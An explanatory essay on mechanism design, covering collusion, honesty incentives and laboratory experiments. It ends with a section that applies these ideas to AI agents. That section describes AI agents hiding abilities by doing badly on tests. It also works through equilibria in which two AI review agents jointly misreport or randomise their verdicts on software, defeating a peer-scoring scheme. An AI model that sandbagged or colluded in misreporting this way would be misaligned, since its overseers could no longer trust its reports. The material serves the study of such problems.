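Many firms pay colleagues jointly, which can turn their ability to coordinate into an advantage. Another of Glover's examples, based on a 1997 paper he wrote with Arya and John Fellingham, has a team of two working together for two periods. A project succeeds with probability 80% if both members work, 40% if one works and 30% if neither does. As before, working costs 1. Each member's bonus for success must be 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5 to make working a best reply to a colleague who works. But a bonus of 1/(0.8 − 0.3) = 2 is enough to make them no worse off when both work than when both shirk.

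The employer can pay 2 in the first period and 2.5 in the second. In the second period, both working is an equilibrium that gives each member 1, and both shirking is another that gives each 0.75. The members can therefore agree that they will work in the second period only if both worked in the first. A member who shirks alone in the first period gains 0.2 immediately but loses 0.25 later, so both work throughout. Expected pay per member is 3.6 over the two periods, compared with 4 if the employer pays 2.5 each time. Here the shirking equilibrium saves the employer money, and an objection clause that removed it would make her worse off.

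Some evidence suggests that real firms pay this way. Glover cites a 2012 study by Li of top executives' pay, in which a model of group incentives similar to this one gave more consistent estimates of the executives' attitudes to risk than a model of individual incentives. The results of a study by Robert Bushman and colleagues from the same year were consistent with longer-serving management teams free-riding less. Both results fit the theory that executives monitor each other, but neither study tested whether an objection clause would have done better.

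Joint pay requires that colleagues can see each other's effort and expect to work together again, which may be true of a management team but not of two contractors at different sites. Colleagues can still settle on shirking in both periods, although they would earn less. Joint pay also becomes expensive when results depend heavily on shared luck. In Glover's two-period example, where each manager has a separate result, relative pay costs 18 per manager whether shared luck guarantees both managers success 10% or 30% of the time. Joint pay costs 15.59 in the first case and 20.82 in the second.

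An employer with a large workforce may not need either method. Lockwood studied a model with very many agents whose costs are independent, and proved that the principal loses nothing by making honesty a dominant strategy for everyone. No single report affects the overall distribution of reports, which is predictable and the same for every agent. In the workshops, head office had to pay to remove the second equilibrium because there were only two managers and it used each to check the other.

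## How much depends on what the agents know and want?

Head office can ruin Ruth and Tom's contracts by slightly misjudging how often their working conditions match. The agents' own small doubts can do similar damage, even when the principal has made no mistake.

### A slight doubt about one's own preferences

In state 2, the energy authority's two-by-two mechanism has a bad equilibrium in which Bob says "oil" and Alice says "coal". The authority expected Alice to avoid it, because she prefers nuclear power to coal in that state, so saying "coal" can only hurt her.

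Now suppose Alice is 99.9% sure the state is 2, while Bob knows the state. Bob might say "oil" in state 2 and let her decide in state 1. Her message would then matter only in state 1, where she wants coal, so "coal" would be her best message. Saying "coal" is therefore no longer weakly dominated, and the bad equilibrium returns. A doubt of one in a million would have the same effect, because any chance of state 1 is enough.

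Chung and Ely proved that no mechanism can avoid this problem if the social choice function isn't Maskin monotonic. They assume that an agent who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state, which holds if he has strict preferences over everything that affects him. Suppose the principal wants a in state 1 but not in state 2, although a doesn't fall in any agent's ranking from state 1 to state 2. The messages that produce a in state 1 are still a Nash equilibrium in state 2, so the mechanism can exclude them in state 2 only if some agent's message becomes weakly dominated.

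That message wasn't dominated in state 1. So for any alternative that dominates it in state 2, the other agents could send some combination of messages against which the original does better in state 1. If the agent is slightly unsure which state it is, the others, who know, could send that combination in state 1 and their equilibrium messages in state 2. The original message then does better than the alternative in state 1 and no worse in state 2, so nothing dominates it. Plurality voting and the other rules that became possible when agents avoided dominated strategies are therefore no longer possible.

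This requires an agent to be unsure of his own preferences. Chung and Ely also show that if each agent is certain of his own ranking and doubts only the others', every dominated message stays dominated. Clara knows whether she prefers land, so the mechanism for three heirs is fairly safe. An inspector's preference for a retest over deployment depends on whether the system is faulty, and he may suspect that a colleague knows more about that than he does. Chung and Ely's example is an employer whose willingness to take risks depends on future profits. Those profits depend on how hard an employee has worked, which the employee knows better than she does.

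Double implementation loses no further rules, because it already requires monotonicity. It also removes bad equilibria more robustly. If an agent strictly gains by abandoning a joint lie, a small enough doubt can't cancel the gain. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes two properties that protect a mechanism. The desired outcome should come from an equilibrium in which each agent has only one best reply, and a small change in what agents know should never create equilibria far from the existing ones. Every finite mechanism has the second property, including the estate mechanism with eight messages per heir. That mechanism also has the first, because an heir who lies while the other sibling is honest always ends up worse off.

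An agent's certainty about the others can also be a problem. In the mechanism for three heirs, Clara gains nothing by telling the truth about herself once she is sure that David and Emma will be honest. The executor can avoid this by using another mechanism, because her rule is monotonic. She couldn't if her rule failed a close variant of monotonicity, as Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) point out in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*. Any mechanism that implements such a rule by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies has a state in which some agent who knows that the others will be honest has another reply that is just as good as honesty.

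### Challenges in several stages

Letting the agents move in turn doesn't solve the problem. Aghion and colleagues use an example by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which a good is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both traders know the quality but a court doesn't, and the price should equal the value. This rule isn't monotonic, so the traders use a procedure with three stages:

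1. The buyer reports the quality. If he says "high", he pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If he says "low", the seller either accepts 10 or challenges him.
3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

A buyer who falsely says "low" will accept the offer at stage 3, because 14 − 6 = 8 is better than an even chance of a good worth 14. The seller gets 15 by challenging him, and the buyer is left with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas honesty would have given him 0. If the good is worth 10, the buyer will refuse the offer, because 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than an even chance of a good worth 10. The seller therefore doesn't challenge a true "low".

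Suppose the seller occasionally misjudges the quality, while the buyer almost never does. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller who had seen high quality but heard "low" would assume he had misjudged the quality, and wouldn't challenge. The buyer could then lie and keep 4. So honesty isn't an equilibrium, however rare the seller's mistakes are. This alone may do little harm, because if the buyer is certain of the quality, there is an equilibrium in which he lies just often enough to keep the seller suspicious, and he lies less often when the seller's mistakes are rarer.

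The damage is greater if the buyer can also be wrong. Suppose when the two traders' impressions differ, the less favourable one is usually right. Aghion and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen low quality, conclude that the good was worth only 10, and refuse the offer. The seller would then pay the fine, so he doesn't challenge, and the buyer pays 10 for a good worth 14. Aghion and colleagues also prove that every finite multi-stage mechanism for a non-monotonic rule has a bad equilibrium of this kind under some arbitrarily small doubts.

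The buyer in this equilibrium learns what he wants from the seller's behaviour. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, object that people usually know their own preferences best. They prove that if agents are certain of their own preferences, mechanisms in which two agents move one after the other withstand small doubts, although longer ones often don't. In their example, a firm offers a high or low wage, and only a worker with a good alternative would refuse the low one. A firm that is nearly sure which kind of worker it faces can make the right offer. But if the firm knew the worker's alternatives better than he did, he might take a low offer as a sign that his alternatives were good and refuse it. The firm would then have to offer everyone the high wage.

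The procedure in which Ruth may accuse Tom of shirking has three stages, counting Tom's decision whether to work. It fails if Ruth sometimes mistakes work for shirking or shirking for work, even though Tom knows exactly what he has done. If she is certain that Tom shirks, she will accuse him even when he seems to have worked, because she will assume she was mistaken about what she saw. Tom then pays the fine of 2 whatever he does. Working costs him 1, and in the worst case it makes the bet that follows worth only 0.5 to him, so he shirks, as she expected.

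### When agents care only about money

All these mechanisms need at least one agent whose preferences depend on the truth. Suppose three engineers care only about their fees, and the principal can base the fees only on their reports. Each combination of reports pays an engineer the same amount whatever the bridge's condition, so the engineers play the same game in every case. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. The engineers can play the same equilibrium whether the bridge is sound or faulty, and the principal then learns nothing about the bridge from their reports.

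Avoiding weakly dominated strategies doesn't help, because a finite game always has an undominated equilibrium too. The problem remains if each engineer has only a private impression of the bridge. As long as his colleagues ignore their impressions, his own doesn't help him predict their reports, so he has no reason to use it. The two analysts who always said "high" were in an equilibrium like this. An infinite mechanism doesn't help either if all the engineers know whether the bridge is sound, because any equilibrium for a sound bridge is also an equilibrium for a faulty one.

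Kartik and colleagues give the example of a court that wants a defendant to pay for the damage he caused. Whatever the damage was, the defendant wants to pay less and the plaintiff wants to receive more. The court therefore needs somebody who dislikes lying, unless it can find outside evidence or tie the reports to a decision about which the parties' preferences do depend on the facts.

### The possibility that somebody is honest

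*Epistemological Mechanism Design* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) shows that even a remote possibility of honesty can be enough to make honest reporting the only equilibrium. Suppose two engineers know that a bridge is faulty, and each reports a probability that it is. The principal fines each of them in proportion to the squared difference between their reports. An engineer who cares only about money does best to report what he expects his colleague to report on average. One who also dislikes lying will report slightly more than that, up to a maximum of 1.

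They prove that full honesty is the only equilibrium unless it is *common knowledge* that all agents are selfish, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To see why, suppose some reports are below 1, and consider the lowest report that anyone might make. Someone who dislikes lying wouldn't make it, because he reports more than the average he expects, and that average can't be below the lowest report. So only a selfish agent would make it. Since he reports exactly the average he expects, he must be certain that his colleagues are making the lowest report too. He is therefore certain that they are selfish, that they are certain their colleagues are selfish, and so on, which makes it common knowledge that everyone is selfish.

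The theorem applies even if all the agents are selfish and know it, provided that someone along the chain of beliefs suspects honesty. But the incentives can be very small. Suppose the fine is 1,000 times the squared difference between two engineers' reports, an honest engineer would pay 20 to tell the whole truth rather than a complete lie, and each engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is honest. If both start by planning to report 0, an honest engineer would do best to report 0.01, and a selfish one 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. By staying at 0, the selfish engineer loses only 1,000 × 0.0001² = 0.00001. Making the fine ten times as large would cut this loss to a tenth, because an honest engineer would then have more reason to stay close to his colleague's report.

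Agents may also have motives other than money and honesty, such as a wish to give the same answer every time. Matsushima and Noda expect reports to settle near the truth if such motives are weaker than the wish to be honest. They suggest recruiting people from varied backgrounds, because someone who thinks all the others are just like him may rule out that any of them is honest.

The method also extends to agents with private signals, provided that any two signals are more likely than not to match. Each agent submits a series of reports all at once. The principal compares the first with 1/2, and each later one with 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether a colleague's previous report was below, at or above 1/2. Honest agents lean towards the truth in their first report. Selfish agents who think a colleague may be honest lean the same way in their second, and the effect spreads through the later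 reports. If the series is long enough, everyone's last report is on the correct side of 1/2.

### Making honesty free

A slight dislike of lying has more influence when telling the truth leaves an agent no worse off. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, use this to implement any rule that satisfies no veto power, whether or not it is monotonic. They need at least three agents, one of whom is partially honest, and the principal doesn't have to know which one. The principal ignores a lone dissenter, so if all the agents are telling the same lie, the partially honest one will switch to the truth because this doesn't change the outcome. Dutta and Sen still need an integer game for other disagreements, and with only two agents some rules can't be implemented even if both are partially honest. Mukherjee and colleagues relied on the same kind of agent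 to implement rules without assuming an equilibrium.

Kartik and colleagues' mechanism needs only two agents and no integer game. In the court case, suppose the damage is either 20,000 or 50,000, and both parties know which and report a figure. The plaintiff's figure decides what the defendant pays, and the court fines the plaintiff 40,000 if the two figures differ. The defendant's report has no effect on his own payment, so even the slightest dislike of lying makes the truth strictly better for him, whatever the plaintiff says. The plaintiff can therefore expect the defendant to tell the truth. Overstating the damage would gain the plaintiff 30,000 but bring a fine of 40,000, so he tells the truth as well. Reaching this outcome takes only two rounds of deleting strictly dominated messages, so no bad equilibrium appears when the parties have small doubts.

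The weak point is the defendant's indifference. If he would enjoy seeing the plaintiff fined more than he dislikes lying, he no longer has a reliable reason to be honest. He would also like the plaintiff to believe that he will report 20,000 whatever the damage was, because the plaintiff would then have to claim 20,000 too. Announcing this shouldn't convince the plaintiff, but signing a contract that obliges the defendant to give a friend 100,000 if he reports 50,000 could.

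### Agreements on the side

Baliga and Brusco (2000), in *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation*, distinguish between agents who coordinate their messages and agents who renegotiate the outcome afterwards. Renegotiation is especially restrictive when there are only two agents, who can pay each other freely. They always bargain to an efficient outcome, so one can gain only at the other's expense. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that all equilibria of such a game give the same payoffs, so the principal achieves nothing more by assuming that the agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. If the agents dislike risk, she may be able to punish both with a lottery, provided they can't renegotiate until after the draw.

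A third person makes punishment easier, even if he knows nothing about the state. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a fine paid to an outsider is a transfer, so renegotiation is not a problem. Sjöström's mechanism for efficient functions, which needs at least three agents, withstands both collusion and renegotiation. It requires that when the other agents start with nothing, an agent who starts with something he likes better also ends up better off after bargaining. According to Maskin and Sjöström, no group of agents can upset the mechanism's equilibria with a plan that they would all gain from and then keep to. The result doesn't cover the executor's division rule, because that rule isn't efficient. If only Clara prefers land, David gets four hectares that are worth 5,000 each to him and 20,000 each to her, so he will sell them to her.

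Baliga and Brusco obtain a similar result with a finite multi-stage mechanism. They sometimes add an outsider who receives nothing in equilibrium but can help expose a joint lie. With two agents, they find that letting the agents coordinate their messages causes no problems beyond those caused by renegotiation, because when every outcome is efficient, no joint change of plan can benefit both agents.

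These results assume that agents can't sign binding agreements about their messages. Baliga and Brusco defend this assumption by arguing that the principal may control the legal system and can declare such agreements void. If agents can enforce their agreements, several of the earlier constructions fail. Suppose the three inspectors know that a system is faulty. Inspectors 1 and 3 both prefer deploying it to holding it back, so they sign an agreement to report "sound, deploy" under Maskin's mechanism, which leaves inspector 2 as the only dissenter. If he asks the principal to hold the system back, she refuses, because he would have preferred holding it back even if it had been sound. Without the agreement, inspector 1 would have dissented too and tried to win his favourite outcome in the number race.

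Inspectors 1 and 3 can also defeat the thousand-box form cheaply. They are the majority in every box, so by writing "sound" throughout they get the faulty system deployed 99% of the time. Each pays a fine of 15, although the decision may be worth thousands to him. The fines are small so that honest mistakes aren't punished heavily, but this also makes them too small to stop a binding agreement to lie.

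Ruth and Tom could agree in writing always to make small batches. Under the contract that lets them confess, each would give up a gain of only 0.04 in easy conditions, but get a satisfaction of 9 instead of about 5.

Collusion doesn't always hurt the principal. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) show that in a large class of cases with risk-neutral agents, the principal can get any payoff she could have got without collusion. Ruth and Tom dislike risk, so this result doesn't cover them.

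Maskin and Sjostrom note that the principal may also want to break her own rules after an objection, because of what it reveals about the state. Suppose all three inspectors call a faulty system sound, and inspector 1 objects by asking for a retest. He would have a reason to ask only if the system were faulty, so the principal now knows the truth and would rather hold the system back than order a pointless retest. But inspector 1 likes holding it back even less than deploying it. If he expects her to act on what she has learned, he will keep quiet, and the joint lie will remain an equilibrium.

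## Do people play the intended equilibrium?

Inspector 1 keeps quiet because he predicts how the principal will interpret his objection. Agents in this theory routinely think several moves ahead and trust each other to do the same, but real people may not. Experimenters have run several of these mechanisms with students playing for money.

### A small version of Maskin's mechanism

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003) ran the closest test of the canonical mechanism in *An experiment on Nash implementation*. Sixty students in Barcelona played ten rounds in groups of three that changed every round. The state in each round was the colour of a drawn card (red, yellow or green), which everyone learned. Each student then named a colour, one of three outcomes and a number from 1 to 3. If all three named different colours, a modulo game decided whose outcome won. Each outcome paid one student 1,500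 pesetas, another 1,000 and the third 500. Students earned about $10 on average.

If nobody randomises, all three name the true colour in every equilibrium. Naming it along with your favourite outcome is also undominated, so this mechanism works under both theories of behaviour as long as nobody randomises.

The groups reached the intended outcome in 68 of 100 cases. A planner who ignored the students but knew in advance which colour would come up most often in each session would have reached it in 50. All three students in a group told the truth together only about 13% of the time, but the mechanism required the truth only from the student who liked the intended outcome best and one of the other two. Students told the truth 93% of the time when the intended outcome was their favourite, 55% when it was their second choice and 23% when it was their last.

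A student in that last position has little reason to be honest, because if the other two tell the truth, he gets his worst outcome whatever he says. In a second version, the experimenters fined a lone dissenter 100 or 200 pesetas if his dissent didn't change the outcome, which made telling the truth his only best reply if the other two were honest. Truth-telling in the last position rose from 23% to 44%, and the groups reached the intended outcome in 80 of 100 cases. The modulo game decided 7% of cases, down from 18%.

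Some people in the last position told the truth even without the fine, which is odd. Cabrales and colleagues suggest an explanation they admit is ad hoc: mild risk aversion and a taste for honesty, which they estimate at roughly 190 pesetas. If they are right, some people will give up money to be honest, which is more than the theory of partially honest agents requires.

The students were worse at avoiding dominated messages. In this mechanism, naming an outcome other than your favourite can only hurt you, but they did it 16% of the time.

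### How many steps did they take?

Glazer and Rosenthal had argued with Abreu and Matsushima about how people would behave in an experiment that neither side had run. Sefton and Yavaş ran it with 180 students at Pennsylvania State University and reported the results in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (1996).

In the first half of the study, 90 students played a game in which two people each choose red or blue. Two reds earn each player 480 points, two blues earn each 240, and a mismatch earns nothing. A hundred points were worth 25 cents. Without intervention, nearly everyone chooses red. The experimenters acted as a principal who wants the players to choose blue. They split the choice into 4, 8 or 12 pieces and took 90 points from whoever chose red first, or from both players if they did so in the same piece.

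With 8 pieces, a pair of reds is worth 60 points, so you do better by staying with blue one piece longer than your partner. Repeating the argument leads to blue in every piece, and the same is true with 12. With 4 pieces, a pair of reds is worth 120 points, which is more than the fine, so the argument fails at the first step.

The students did the opposite of what this predicts. With 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 chose blue throughout in the final round. With 8 or 12, only about one form in thirty was entirely blue over the last seven rounds. In all three sessions, students typically chose blue three or four times, then switched to red and stayed with it. Sefton and Yavaş interpret this as about four steps of reasoning. I think that fits the 8- and 12-piece forms better than the 4-piece form, where there is nothing to deduce. Some of the early blue choices may just reflect caution about the fine.

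They call this planning problem unusual because the principal wants an outcome that is worse for both players, but a principal whose agents earn more by lying together faces the same problem. In the second half of the study, another 90 students played a game in which blue was better for both players but riskier. Even then, only 38% of the 12-piece forms were entirely blue, and by the final round none of the 8-piece forms were.

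Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, ran a similar game on computers with 174 students, who earned about $17 on average. The game had ten pieces, a fine of 50 cents, and total payoffs of $2 each for matching on the players' preferred choice and $1 each for matching on the intended one. In half the sessions the players chose simultaneously, and 15% of games over the 14 paid rounds ended exactly as predicted. In the other half they chose in turn, as in Glazer and Perry's version, which is supposed to be easier to reason through, and 10% of games did. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Results varied far more between groups of students, from 0% to 37% in the simultaneous version.

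Practice helped. In the simultaneous version, none of the 43 games in the first paid round ended as predicted, but 30% did in the last. Students rarely used strictly dominated strategies, even at the start, but they had trouble with the later steps of reasoning, which depend on what the other player will work out.

Counting only perfect forms is a harsh test, though. In the inspectors' version of this mechanism, the principal picks one box at random, so a partly honest form is still useful to her. Averaged across sessions, 68% of individual choices were the intended ones in the simultaneous version, and 53% were in the sequential version.

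That is less comforting for long forms. Somebody who lies after the first four boxes has filled in 40% of a ten-box form honestly, but only 0.4% of the inspectors' thousand-box form. The principal can't shorten that form much, since she would need about 50 boxes even if she followed inspector 1's first answer 10% of the time.

### When learning stops too early

As Cabrales and Ponti found, people may never learn to avoid weakly dominated messages that rarely cost them anything. The energy authority's two-by-two mechanism shows how this happens. In state 2 the authority wants nuclear power. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Bob's first:

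| | Alice: "coal" | Alice: "nuclear" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob: "oil"** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Bob: "Alice decides"** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Imagine a large population of Bobs and another of Alices, who meet in random pairs. Let x be the share of Bobs who let Alice decide, and y the share of Alices who say "nuclear". Letting Alice decide earns a Bob 3y on average, while "oil" always earns him 2. Saying "nuclear" earns an Alice x more than saying "coal". If messages spread in proportion to how much better they pay, x and y change at the rates

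x′ = x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and y′ = y(1 − y)x.

Suppose that at first half the Bobs let Alice decide (x = 0.5) and 30% of the Alices say "nuclear" (y = 0.3). Bobs who let Alice decide then earn only 0.9, so they become rarer. The Alices gradually learn to say "nuclear", but only from Bobs who let them decide, so their learning slows as those Bobs disappear. The ratio (1 − x) / (y²(1 − y)) stays constant, so we can calculate where the process ends. Nearly all the Bobs say "oil", and about 50% of the Alices say "nuclear". Letting Alice decide would pay better than "oil" only if more than two-thirds of the Alices said "nuclear".

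If half the Alices had said "nuclear" at the start, the share would have passed two-thirds in time and the population would have reached the intended equilibrium. So the same mechanism can succeed or fail depending on people's first guesses. The failure also depends on the Alices learning slowly, since Alices who switched straight to their best reply would all say "nuclear" as long as any Bob let them decide.

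If a population in this model starts with every message in use and settles down, it must settle on a Nash equilibrium. Double implementation helps because it leaves no bad Nash equilibrium to settle on, but it doesn't guarantee that the population will settle. Cabrales and colleagues cite a more reassuring result from 1999, that people of limited rationality reach the equilibrium and stay there if it is strict, meaning that each agent has only one best reply. They added the fine in Barcelona for this reason.

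### Mistakes that cost nothing

Saijo and colleagues proposed secure implementation as a benchmark for experiments. If people don't play the intended equilibrium when honesty is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the intended outcome, they are unlikely to play it under more demanding mechanisms. Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato ran this test in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006).

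One experiment compared a pivotal mechanism, like the one for the two neighbours and their fence, with a secure one that worked like the flatmates' thermostat. Honesty is a dominant strategy in both. According to *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, participants played their dominant strategies in 50% of outcomes with the pivotal mechanism and 81% with the secure one. The instructions included detailed payoff tables, so difficulty in calculating payoffs probably doesn't explain the gap.

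The two examples suggest a better explanation. If one neighbour reports −30 for the fence, the other gets the same result whether he truthfully reports 10 or falsely reports −30, so he can't learn from experience that the false report is a mistake. With the thermostat, a report that is d degrees off always lowers a flatmate's payoff by d²/2, whatever the other reports, so an error of 4 degrees lowers it by 8.

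Even so, almost a fifth of the outcomes missed in the secure mechanism, under about the best conditions a designer could hope for.

### Fines that provoke retaliation

A different problem in multi-stage mechanisms is retaliation. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, studied procedures with large fines for lying and for unjustified challenges. They found that people who were fined retaliated against the challenger, even when the challenge was legitimate.

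Retaliation can be tempting in Hart and Moore's procedure for the buyer and seller. When the seller has caught the buyer lying about a good worth 14 to him, the buyer gets 8 by accepting the offer to buy it for 6, and 7 on average by refusing. Refusing therefore costs the buyer only 1. If the seller has no use for the good himself, it costs the seller 24, turning his gain of 15 into a loss of 9. A buyer who is angry enough to give up 1 to punish the seller this much will refuse.

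The seller can foresee this. He gets 10 if he lets the lie pass, so he should challenge only if he thinks the buyer will accept the offer with probability at least 19/24, or about 79%. If more than about a fifth of buyers retaliate, sellers do better not to challenge, and buyers can lie safely.

Adjusting the fine or the price would do little to fix the mechanism. With a fine below 8, a liar would end up better off than an honest buyer even after a challenge. Lowering the price from 6 would make refusal more expensive for the liar, but below 5, a buyer whose good really was of low quality would also accept, and the seller could then profit from false challenges. Refusing can therefore never cost the liar more than 2.

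Fehr and colleagues added a taste for reciprocity to the theory, which explained the behaviour they saw. They then used the revised theory to design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

People also lie in these procedures for reasons other than retaliation. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism. It failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases, even when both traders knew exactly what the good was worth. Many of the lies came from people with pessimistic beliefs. Someone who doubts that the other trader will respond sensibly has less reason to trust the mechanism's sequence of threats and replies.

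### When a joint lie remains possible

Han and Leal (2024), in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, studied agents who can lie together in equilibrium. In their experiment, two principals compete for the services of two agents. Neither principal can see the other's offers, so each asks both agents whether the rival has departed from its announced terms. If both say yes, the principal switches to a second set of payments, meant to punish the rival. If the reports conflict, the principal pays the agents nothing. When the second set of payments is more generous than the first, the agents gain by both reporting a departure that never happened.

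This is much like paying the two analysts to agree. Still, both agents told the truth in 67.3% of cases, and 29.4% of agents never sent a false report. That is better than Brown and colleagues' result with neutral labels, but their beginners lost nothing by being the only one to lie, whereas Han and Leal's agents lost their pay if their reports conflicted.

Repetition made the agents better at coordinating, on lies as well as on the truth, and conflicting reports became less common. The estimated probability that both agents would lie rose from about 9% at the beginning to just under 20% at the end, and in many groups it reached nearly 40%. About half the groups told the truth almost the whole time.

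Agents in groups that managed a joint lie at least once earned about 8% less than those in groups that never did. Han and Leal take this as a sign of how hard it is to coordinate on a lie. I suspect this deterrent would be much weaker for colleagues who could talk to each other first, because they wouldn't need to find out by trial and error whether the other was willing to lie.

### Which features help?

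The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single experiment. The groups in Barcelona succeeded more often when a fine made honesty strictly better than lying, and the secure mechanism clearly outperformed the pivotal one. Participants also did better with shorter forms in the first of Sefton and Yavaş's games, although a form with fewer boxes is easier to fill in perfectly anyway.

The case for having few messages is weaker, because it relies on comparing different studies. Students in Barcelona had 27 possible messages, and those in Katok and colleagues' simultaneous game had 1,024. Their success rates, 68% and 15% respectively, aren't comparable, because the first counts intended outcomes and the second counts perfect play by everyone. All three students in a Barcelona group told the truth only 13% of the time, so people seem to have been about equally bad at playing the exact equilibrium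 in both experiments.

The temptations also differed. In Barcelona, the three students' preferences conflicted, so no false colour suited all of them. In the red and blue games where the principal wanted the worse outcome, both players could double their earnings, before any fine, by ignoring her wishes.

Whether people keep the same partner also matters. Katok and colleagues cite a study by Clark and Sefton in which an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism worked better with repeated partners, but in that study the principal wanted the outcome that was best for the players. When Han and Leal's agents could gain by lying, experience with each other made joint lies more common. Most of the other experiments rematched strangers every round, which probably makes collusion look rarer than it would be among colleagues.

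None of these experiments directly tests whether double implementation is worth its extra restrictions. A direct test would need the same people to do the same task under two mechanisms, one with bad Nash equilibria that depend on dominated messages and one with no bad equilibria. Dividing Clara and David's estate would be a good task, since the executor could use the same rule under either mechanism.

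## Can these methods keep AI agents honest?

The experimenters knew that the students in these experiments wanted money, but someone who uses an AI system may not know what it wants or what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory for such agents. An agent's type covers its aims, the actions it can carry out, and its beliefs, including those about the other agents. An agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. The agent reports its type and then acts, so the human needs it to report honestly and then follow instructions.

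Even in an ordinary team of language models, each agent has information it could hide, because it reads material that its supervisor never sees (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*). Unlike an employer, though, the human can offer large rewards without spending money, because rewards in training are only numbers.

### Agents that score each other

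Bergemann and colleagues use this freedom in a method called peer scoring. Each agent reports its type. The human looks up what an agent of that type would believe about the others, and scores that belief against the others' reports. The score is twice the probability the belief assigned to those reports, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. If the others are honest, a false report lowers an agent's average score by the squared distance between the beliefs of its true type and the type it reported.

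The human multiplies the score by a large number Λ. She subtracts whatever the reported type would gain from the action itself, so that an honest agent no longer cares which action she wants. An agent that disobeys receives an infinite penalty. If a false report could otherwise gain an agent at most M, and the squared distance between any two types' beliefs is at least δ, then Λ = M/δ is enough. Suppose one type gives the other agent a 67% chance of being competent and another gives it 66%. Then δ is 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 and Λ is 5,000 times M, which would require larger payments than any employer could make.

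With these rewards, the human can get any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the other agents. But this is partial implementation, which means that honesty is an equilibrium but not necessarily the only one. The paper leaves robust full implementation for future work.

### The other equilibria

Their two-agent example fits a software review. A program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, both agents see H (nothing wrong). If it is faulty, one of them, chosen at random, sees L (a flaw) and the other sees H. The human wants both agents to approve a sound program and reject a faulty one, and gets 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. Each agent always prefers to approve. The human therefore tells them to approve only if both report H. With Λ = 1, their scores are:

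| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **L** | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent reports honestly. An agent that has seen H assigns probability 2/3 to the other having seen H, so it earns 5/9 on average by reporting H and 1/3 by reporting L. An agent that has seen L knows the other has seen H, so it earns 1 by reporting L and 7/9 by reporting H. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives the human a payoff of 1.

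The same table contains worse equilibria, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever they have seen. This is an equilibrium because switching would lower agent 1's payoff from 1/9 to −1 and agent 2's from 1 to 7/9. The agents reject every program and are right half the time, which is worth 1/2 to the human, and she could have had that without asking them. Each report is the only best reply to the other, so the equilibrium survives even if the agents avoid weakly dominated strategies. Agent 2 prefers it to the honest one, which earns each agent only 2/3 on average.

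In another equilibrium, the agents' verdicts are less accurate than a coin toss. Agents that have seen L always report H, and agents that have seen H report L a quarter of the time. An agent does better to report L if it thinks the probability that the other will report L is below 1/6, and to report H if that probability is higher. An agent that has seen H puts the probability at 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, so it does equally well with either report. An agent that has seen L puts it at 1/4, so it reports H. The agents approve 9/16 of sound programs and reject 1/4 of faulty ones, which makes them right about 41% of the time.

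Penalising both agents when either one disobeys creates another equilibrium, in which both disobey because neither can escape the penalty by obeying alone. It does help here if the agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, since disobeying never benefits an agent and sometimes harms it. The human can also remove this equilibrium by penalising only the agent that disobeys.

### Adding an objection

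Ruth's contract removed the bad equilibrium by letting her object to Tom's behaviour, and we can try the same thing here. Suppose agent 1 can attach an objection to its report. If it objects and agent 2 reports L, agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 pays a fine of K. If agent 2 reports H instead, agent 1 loses 1 for objecting.

Honest reporting is still an equilibrium after this change. If agent 2 is honest, agent 1 thinks agent 2 will report L with probability at most 1/3, so agent 1 would lose at least 1/3 on average by objecting. The lie in which agent 2 always reports L is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would object every time, and with K above 2/9 agent 2 would then rather report H.

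But a mixed version of the lie remains. Agent 1 always reports H and objects with probability 2/(9K). Agent 2 ignores what it has seen and reports H or L with equal probability. Agent 1 wins and loses its objections equally often, so it doesn't mind whether it objects. Agent 2 earns 7/9 by reporting H and 1 − K × 2/(9K) = 7/9 by reporting L, so it doesn't mind either. The agents approve half of all programs at random, which is again worth 1/2 to the human. A bigger fine doesn't help, because agent 1 just objects less often (about 2% of the time with K = 10 and 0.2% with K = 100) and agent 2 behaves as before.

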